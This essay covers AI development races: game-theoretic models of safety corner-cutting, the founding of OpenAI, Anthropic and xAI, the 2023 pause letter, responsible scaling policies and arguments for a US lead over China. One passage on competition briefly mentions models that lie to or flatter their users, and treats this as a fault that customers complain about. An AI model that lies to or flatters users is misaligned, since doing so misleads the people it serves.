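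Adding teams usually raises the risk. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, a team's safety cuts can cause harm only if that team wins, and its chance of winning is one in two with two teams but one in five with five. The benefit of moving ahead stays the same, so each team cuts more as the number of teams grows. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that setting, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

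"Racing to the Precipice" found, unexpectedly, that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. A team that knows every team's capability cuts corners whenever the race is close, which can happen even between strong teams. But this knowledge can also lower the risk when enmity between teams is low and risk-taking matters more than skill. With two teams, enmity at 0.25 and *µ* (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) at 0.5, the risk is 73% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

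### What luck changes

In Armstrong's 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a version in which two states race for a powerful and dangerous military technology. A new quantity, decisiveness (*m*), determines how reliably better performance brings victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win and the model becomes Armstrong's again.

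A race is decisive when a small improvement settles the contest. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Luck also changes how information affects the race. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, the race is safer if each state knows both its own capability and its rival's.

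In one of their simulations, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier than secrecy once *m* passes 6. At the same values, the 2013 formulas, which describe perfect decisiveness, put the risk at about 49% in both settings, so secrecy would barely reduce it in that case. In both papers, states are at least as safe if they do not know even their own capability.

The practical advice is therefore for governments to show one another how far they have got early in research, when progress is mostly guesswork, and to keep this secret near the end of the race. But decisiveness is hard to measure, and a government that wrongly believes hype about rapid, certain progress will take risks for little gain.

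The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles. They feared blackmail or even a surprise attack, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. The paper uses the space race to illustrate the danger of openness. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, sped it up.

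These cases fit the model only loosely. The missile race was largely a contest to have more missiles, which the paper distinguishes from a race for a new technology, and the paper concedes that the space race was less dangerous than many others. Neither case shows how much safety the participants gave up. The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the project. It later carried out the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable, but the worry lasted until the test was over.

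### One winner, one trade-off, one shared disaster

The 2013 model gives the whole prize to the first team to finish. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call the case for a definite endpoint speculative. They write that AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that latecomers can do well by copying the leader's research and learning from its customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models companies that compete over many rounds and divide the market in each round according to their speed, so a company that loses the final prize still earns something along the way.

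Nuclear weapons give some support to both views. It mattered greatly who built the bomb first during the Second World War, but an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expresses doubt that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. In the model, a smaller prize has the same effect as lower enmity. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm.

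The second assumption is that safety and speed trade off directly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait until they understand a technology well enough to use it with less risk. In this model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe an earlier version of this work in which progress on safety and performance reinforce each other. In that version, a wide gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high, whereas in Armstrong's model a wider lead always lets the leader be safer.

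Teams in the 2013 model also know exactly how safe they are. But Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe. If they do, the race may favour whichever developer is most optimistic about its own precautions.

The third assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) also models an AI race, but the risk falls only on the player that ignores safety. The same change to the 2013 model would make some races safer. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, for example, the trailing team would receive 0.75 whether or not the leader's AI failed. It would then have less reason to overtake, and the leader could raise its safety from 0.8 to 0.95. At an enmity of 1, nothing would change, because the trailing team gets nothing from the leader's victory anyway.

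Emery-Xu and his co-authors also suggest that autocracies may mind a shared disaster less than democracies do, an idea they take from research on casualties in war. In that version of their model, a democracy facing a more reckless autocracy responds by cutting its own safety.

Recent experimental evidence supports part of the theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. As the models predict, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. Participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain their decisions. A laboratory game cannot show how a company's board or a government would behave.

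### The danger of talking about a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who each ran a research centre at the University of Cambridge, worried that even describing AI development as a race was dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they distinguish the danger of this rhetoric from the dangers of an actual race and of someone winning it.

Rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because competitors act on what they believe about one another. In the 2013 model, if the leader were 0.2 ahead and speeches and headlines raised the trailing team's enmity from 0.25 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 80%, even though neither team had become better at building AI. In an actual race, teams cut corners, as the models describe. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that competitors may also neglect governance and that the risk of conflict may grow.

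Winning the race is dangerous because it would concentrate power in the winning group. The 2013 model omits this danger. It counts any AI that works as intended as a success, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else, and it accounts for a rival's bad intentions only through the enmity other teams feel toward that rival.

The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. According to *Best Paper Award*, a notice from Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre, CSER, the Partnership on AI, an organization of leading AI companies, sponsored the award. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe the development of AI in ways that encourage collaboration. But they acknowledged that the race rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition among companies for scarce researchers and China's announced goal of global leadership. DeepMind made counteroffers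 to OpenAI's recruits, for example, which different language would not have prevented.

Others soon raised the same objection about governments. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and by 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI plans. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the idea of an AI arms race is a mistaken view of the risks and creates new ones. A later collection of essays from Cambridge, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warns that the idea of a race can become self-fulfilling even if it is inaccurate. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article on anti-Chinese rhetoric in the debate, observes that talk of an American race with China became more prominent despite these warnings.

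### When companies can cooperate on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI when they published their paper in July 2019. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by being careless. By cooperation they mean only cooperation on safety, so the companies could still compete over everything else.

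They reduce the choice to four possible results for a company with one rival:

- *a*: both are careful;
- *b*: the company is careful and the rival is not;
- *c*: the company is careless and the rival is careful (this *c* is a payoff and has nothing to do with capability);
- *d*: both are careless.

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it does better by being careful itself when

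*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose the four results are worth 3, 0, 4 and 1. The company then does better by being careless, whatever it expects its rival to do. If fines or lost customers reduced *c* from 4 to 2, being careful would be the better choice when *p* was above one half. If the company also had some protection against a careless rival, so that *b* rose from 0 to 0.5, that threshold would fall to one third.

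The inequality yields the five conditions that Askell and colleagues say favour cooperation. A company is more likely to cooperate when it has high trust in its rival (a high *p*), gains a lot if both are careful (*a*), loses little if it alone is careful (*b*), gains little from exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and expects to suffer if both are careless (*d*). A company that shows its rival more trust also gives the rival a reason to return it.

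Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, yet competition does not drive them to keep cutting safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers penalize them for failures. AI companies faced weaker pressure because buyers could not judge how safe a complex system was, and developers could not measure it well either. Much of the harm might also fall on people who had never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

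"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) recommends that the industry correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of its work to oversight and reward those who keep to safety standards. But voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Nuclear power companies in the United States inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The paper suggests that this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties. The paper also cites OpenAI's Charter, which promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, as a response to race dynamics, but no comparable outside body could enforce that promise.

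Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can reward care and punish cheating. The authors warn that very rapid progress would remove that advantage by making the race more like a game played once. Two companies that were nearly level in the race would also find it harder to trust each other, because each would have more to gain by cheating.

A company that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage will assign an extremely high value to *c* and an extremely low one to *b*, so it will slow down only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. If it expects a careless winner to lose control of what it builds, the value of *c* is much lower. In 2026, researchers used a moratorium game to work out when each side would prefer to stop.

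## 2019 to 2023: Why companies worried about safety joined the race

In July 2019, while Askell and her colleagues were calling for cooperation on safety, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. By the end of 2023, people who considered advanced AI dangerous had founded two more companies to build it, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT, and Google had rushed to release its own chatbot in response.

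### OpenAI takes investors' money

OpenAI needed Microsoft because computing was expensive. OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit arm that March, expecting to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It knew of no legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission, so it designed one. Investors signed papers that began with a large purple box warning that OpenAI's duty to its Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the business, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

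The company then had about 100 employees and planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". According to Fortune (2019), the board decided that if OpenAI could not beat the big corporations, it would join them. Brockman told the magazine that Microsoft's stake was "significant but not majority". The purple box limited what investors could demand, but OpenAI would need more money from them as its models grew, which gave it a reason to keep them happy.

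### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, had helped discover the scaling laws, which show that AI models improve predictably when developers train them with more data and computing power. This worried him because "anyone can build it if they have enough money", he told *Time* for its 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*. He and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them.

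Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety, according to Fortune. There were personal reasons too. Someone who spoke to Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. Amodei himself would say only that he and his co-founders trusted one another, but *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg interview, says he cited distrust and dishonesty. Brockman and Sutskever had voiced similar doubts about Altman in 2017.

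Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public mission against profit. A trust whose members own no shares elects some of the directors. In mid-2024 the trust chose one of the five, and it was due to choose three by that November. This arrangement gives people without a stake in the laboratory more power over it than any of the plans that OpenAI's founders drew up between 2015 and 2017. But Perrigo points out that power still lies with a small group that answers to nobody.

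### Why Anthropic wanted frontier models

The founders explained their reasoning in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They expected the largest training runs to use about 1,000 times more computation within five years, and they put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. Nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe. The founders also feared that rapid progress would set off races in which companies or nations released AI they could not trust.

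Anthropic's founders argued that, despite these beliefs, they had to be in the business because safety research needs the most capable models. Some of the worst problems may not appear until AI is close to human ability. Certain safety methods work only on large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, which is of little use if the systems argue badly. Researchers also need to see how each method holds up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Renting access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers must inspect a model's inner workings and change its training.

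Anthropic admitted that this created a "difficult trade-off". Research done for safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

The case for building frontier models depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and Anthropic described three possibilities. If alignment is easy, catastrophe is unlikely and Anthropic's own work matters much less. If it is hard but solvable, the company's research could make the difference. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic's job is to prove this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions can stop dangerous AI from being built. The case is therefore strongest in the middle scenario. In the worst one, building the models helps only if it produces evidence in time and that evidence persuades Anthropic's rivals. The company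 conceded that the worst scenario might look like the easy one until very powerful systems existed.

In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster, and that Anthropic had not explained how its actions would affect other laboratories or why those laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Anthropic gave part of an answer six months later, when it began to speak of a "race to the top".

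### ChatGPT and Google's response

Anthropic had already held back a chatbot by the time the essay appeared. It finished training the first version of Claude in 2022, but Amodei decided to keep testing it internally, partly because he did not want to trigger a race. About three months later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perrigo thinks waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told him, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

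Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Bard was built on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had shown off in May 2021 but had not opened to the general public. On 21 March, Google began letting people in the United States and Britain use Bard. In April it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. Google had the underlying technology before ChatGPT came out, so the sudden change was mostly in its willingness to release it. Chow and Perrigo (2023) asked in *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, a *Time* cover story published that February, whether technology companies were repeating old mistakes.

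Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This is a reasonable argument for one company, since a release does less to speed up a race that has already started, but every company that is slightly behind can make the same argument.

### Altman's case for gradual release

Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, during this rush. He warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". In 2015 he had wanted someone other than Google to be first, but the rival he now feared was a government. He did not name a country or say what OpenAI would do about one.

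Altman spent most of the essay arguing for releasing AI in stages. He wrote that experts had usually been wrong about the technology, so OpenAI could not plan for AGI without real-world experience. If it released weaker systems first, it would learn from its mistakes while they were still small, and governments and the public would have time to adapt and write rules. The alternative was to build something very powerful in private and have "one shot to get it right". He also thought that safety would be easier to achieve if the last steps toward superintelligence came more slowly, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

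The argument works only if releasing products does not speed up the whole field. Altman, writing less than three weeks after Google announced its chatbot Bard, saw the problem. He said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, including "accelerating an unsafe race", outweighed the benefits. He did not say how anyone would know when that had happened.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay on open AI research Hassabis had sent to Musk in 2016, compared OpenAI to an oil company in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. His imagined oil company has no regrets about its past and no plans to stop, but promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point. He worried that even an honest company in that position might keep waiting for a final proof of danger that would never come.

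### The pause letter

Altman had written that it might "at some point" be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, quoted this in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The institute called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the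 field. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* reported 1,125 early signatories, three of them from DeepMind and none from OpenAI. The total later passed 31,000.

Many people objected that other countries would catch up during a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that six months was too short for that and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The institute also thought the laboratories might like to pause but felt unable to do so alone, in which case a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. It cited as a precedent the biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

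None of the leading companies accepted the demand. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published that May by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits were so large, the cost of building it fell every year and the number of developers was growing rapidly. They wrote that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Anthropic's reason, given in its founding essay, was that careful researchers would lose touch with the frontier. Amodei later added that the evidence was too weak, telling Perrigo in 2024 that if he told government officials AI was a clear and present danger, "I don't think it would be credible."

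OpenAI's argument is a better reply to a permanent ban than to the letter's call for a six-month pause. A pause by a few companies would not have needed global surveillance, since very few had the computing power to train anything larger than GPT-4. OpenAI had also helped create one of the conditions it cited, because ChatGPT drew in many of the new developers. The institute, for its part, admitted that its governance proposals would take longer than six months but failed to say what would happen if the pause ended before the rules were ready.

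### Katja Grace on thin ice

The researcher Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts project, thought that people on both sides of the debate were too quick to accept that AI was a race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she complained that people who feared a machine that would seize control of the world often wanted to build another such machine first, and neglected the obvious option of trying to prevent both.

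Katja Grace's essay "AI Is Not an Arms Race" appeared in TIME at the end of May 2023. In a classic arms race, she wrote, both sides spend heavily and gain nothing, but either would lose if it stopped alone. She argued that with AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing would hurt even a selfish competitor. Whether hurrying makes sense depends on facts that the arms-race comparison leaves out, such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second and how others respond.

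She preferred to imagine a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint, and he can do it more carefully than Bob.

Grace gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how the incentives can reverse. Suppose the riches are worth 1. If you and Bob both walk, the ice holds and you share them. If one of you sprints, the ice breaks 20% of the time, and otherwise the sprinter takes everything. If you both sprint, it breaks half the time, and otherwise you share the riches. Your expected result then depends on how much you mind drowning:

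| Your choice | Bob's choice | Drowning no worse than losing | Drowning costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Walk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sprint | Walk | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Walk | Sprint | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sprint | Sprint | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Whether you should sprint or walk on the same ice depends on how bad drowning would be. If it is no worse than losing, you should sprint whatever Bob does, and this is an arms race. But if drowning is twice as bad as the riches are good, you should walk even if Bob is already running.

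The founders of safety-minded companies could accept all of this and still join the race. They would say that their running does not add to the danger, or even that it makes Bob run more carefully. Grace would call this the sprinter's usual excuse. She also noted that the racers' interests differ from everyone else's. It may hardly matter to the public whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to the two companies' researchers and investors, and she did not want those people to decide for the rest.

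Grace returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) because so many people had replied that the companies plainly were racing. She did not dispute that they were, but argued that people can race even when the incentives do not reward it. She compared companies hurrying to build AI to cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. She argued that people who wrongly believe the incentives reward racing also believe that their rivals will never agree to stop, so they do not try to persuade them.

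### Musk founds xAI

Musk had once compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). On 12 July 2023, he announced his new AI company, xAI. Less than four months had passed since the pause letter, so the pause he had asked for would still have been in force. *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reported that xAI had 12 staff including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind, and that its goal was to develop AGI safely.

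In an online discussion two days later, Musk said that AGI now seemed to be coming, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. He also said, "You don't want to have a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*), and that "competition makes companies honest" (CMSWire, *Elon Musk launches xAI to solve the universe’s biggest mysteries*). His employee Kyle Kosic, who had come from OpenAI, said the biggest danger of AI was monopolization by a couple of companies.

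Musk could, without hypocrisy, want everyone to stop and still prefer to compete if nobody did. But OpenAI dates the founding of xAI to March 2023, the month of the letter. If that date is right, he started the company before the laboratories had much time to respond. His case for xAI was also nearly the same as the one he and Altman had made for OpenAI in 2015, except that the rival to counter was now OpenAI instead of Google.

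A new competitor makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it may also make everyone less careful. In the 2013 model, more teams usually mean more risk. Which effect matters more depends on whether one fears a powerful winner or an uncontrolled machine. Musk feared both. His only answer to the danger of an uncontrolled machine was that a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI would be the safest kind, but he did not show that curiosity would make an AI care about people.

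### How the race to the top was supposed to work

Critics similarly complained that Anthropic's frontier models added to the competitive pressure it warned about. Amodei could point to 2022, when he held Claude back and the race began anyway. That episode suggests that one company's restraint cannot stop a race, but adding another company could still do harm. Anthropic had justified its first release by how far others had already gone, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable system then available to the public. It had also raised more than $7 billion from investors that included Google, and Amodei expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion each to train that year.

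Anthropic hoped to change what companies competed over. Amodei compared the industry to the prisoner's dilemma, an example of the collective action problem that Askell and her colleagues had described. He wanted to change the incentives so that careful behaviour was also the profitable choice. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's main bet was that it could show "a safer technology makes more money".

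The main tool was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which sorted AI systems into safety levels modelled on those for handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the systems of the day, which might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably enough to be useful. Level 3 covered systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic would have to pause training if its models reached a level before its safeguards did. A company under this rule can only keep growing by solving its safety problems, so its wish to win pushes it to do safety work. Anthropic hoped that if every frontier company adopted the rule, the result would be a "race to the top". *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, presented that November, extended the aim to countries, which would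 build on one another's ideas.

### What rivals copied

Rivals did copy the document. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies by the time of Perrigo's profile, and by 2025 almost every company developing advanced AI had one, according to *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025). But *Don’t rely on a race to the top* comments that if this is a race, it is "not a very fast one", since Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic.

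It is also unclear how much of the copying Anthropic caused. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, an outside group that tests AI models, with originating the framework. The British government was also promoting such policies, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges. Together they might have persuaded the other companies even if Anthropic had never trained a frontier model. But companies are easier to persuade when a leading developer has already accepted such a policy and stayed in business.

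Competition has improved safety most where customers can see the fault. When a model lies to its users or flatters them, they complain, and a company that fixes the problem puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts this but argues that competition does not solve the "adoption problem" of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. Catastrophic risks are hard for customers to see, and one careless company may be enough to cause a disaster.

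Companies have changed their written safety policies more than their behaviour under pressure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, told Pillay of several cases in which companies made their teams "cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a competitor. No law required companies to follow their safety policies at the time. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, had warned in Perrigo's profile that the policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

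The promise to pause was the strongest part of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models in cases where a rival had already done so, according to the critical review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2019 and now works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A promise with that condition puts little pressure on rivals, because Anthropic can drop it if they don't match it.

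## 2024 to 2025: China as the rival to beat

From 2024, the people who argued most forcefully for winning the AI race were worried about the Chinese government rather than another company. Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI to counter Google, and Musk had founded xAI to counter OpenAI. In November 2023, Dario Amodei hoped that countries would build on one another's AI safety rules, as he wanted companies to do. Less than a year later, he proposed that democracies gain a clear lead in AI over their adversaries and use it to set the terms.

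American technology companies had been citing competition from China for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He was describing a commercial loss. By 2024, many people in Washington expected AGI soon and thought that whoever had it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a country that came second might never catch up.

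### Aschenbrenner: the free world must win

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, a series of essays on the road to superintelligence. He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argued that a lead of a year or two could therefore be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991, and that in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

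Nuclear weapons normally protect a country from conquest, but Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would change this. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. His conclusion depends on such conjectures. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralize China's deterrent, since many of its nuclear systems are not networked.

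Aschenbrenner also thought people had dismissed China too early. Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American laboratories, and export controls kept the best chips out of the country. But Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar, a difference he thought a determined state could pay for. Electricity would be a tighter limit than chips, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. But he warned that their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms or even a finished model.

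Leopold Aschenbrenner advised Americans to plan for an all-out effort by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He did not claim that China was already racing.

Aschenbrenner feared a Chinese victory because the resulting dictatorship might never end. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. Robots built for perfect obedience would remove that risk, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner said his argument did not depend on American values being better, because he did not know what the right values were. He wanted societies to remain able to correct their mistakes. Yet he also wrote that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it. To protect against an American who gave in to that temptation, he relied on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US Constitution.

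He considered a treaty "fanciful". Cold War agreements could survive some cheating because each side kept thousands of warheads and a few more made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI could decide everything, a country that secretly restarted its programme might win outright, and each side would expect the other to try.

### Altman's choice between two futures

Altman made a shorter and less military case in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024, under the headline "Who will control the future of AI?" He argued that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI and open access to it, or authoritarian states would use it to "cement and expand their power" (quoted in Losey, 2024, *The Future of AI*). In his February 2023 essay, he had warned of an unnamed autocratic regime, but now he named China and Russia.

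According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*, Altman wanted better security, more infrastructure, a clear trade policy for AI and new international norms. He told Axios that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

In Altman's article, "democratic" AI means AI built by companies in democracies, which voters would not necessarily control. Lockwood, in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, reports that Altman wanted public-private partnerships that would "equip U.S. firms with the computing power" they needed. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Someone could agree with Altman that a Chinese victory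 would be terrible and still want far more public control over OpenAI than he proposed.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024, Amodei published a long essay about the good that AI could do. He expected it to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but he saw "no strong reason" to believe that it would favour democracy or peace. He argued that AI would improve propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats, so democracies would have to fight for the outcome they wanted and needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

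In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea that Transformer traces to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US government. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it (the carrot), much as the United States had once offered peaceful nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

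Amodei hoped the strategy might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival. He called the strategy his "current guess" and thought it would require extraordinarily wise decisions. Soon afterwards, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejected it in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it went against America's own security interests.

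### How the plan was supposed to work

Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote separately, but their proposals combine into one plan:

1. Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
2. Build quickly at home, guard the results and stay well ahead.
3. Spend part of the lead on safety.
4. Offer China a deal once it can see that it will lose.

Chips come first because few companies can make them, and a government can stop physical objects at a border more easily than ideas. The third step comes from Aschenbrenner, who imagined delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that the AI was safe, or moving much of the available computing power to alignment research. A coalition with a two-year lead could delay for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would end up four months behind, so he expected that it would not stop at all.

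Aschenbrenner would offer China the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He would make the offer only when an American victory was certain, because a rival with no hope of winning would have to negotiate.

The timing of the offer is a weak point because, until it arrives, Chinese leaders see a rival trying to gain complete military dominance over them and have to guess what it will do afterwards. Amodei's terms might frighten them more than Aschenbrenner's, since a ruling party could hardly regard them as a guarantee against interference. Amodei wanted the coalition to promote democracy and prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, and he imagined AI tools that would help dissidents and that no dictator could block.

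In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader's safety can be as high as its lead divided by the trailing team's enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, that limit is 0.5. If the leader doubles its lead to 0.4 but frightens its rival so much that enmity also doubles, to 0.8, the limit is still 0.5. By this model, the plan makes an American victory safer only if it increases the American lead by a larger proportion than it increases China's enmity.

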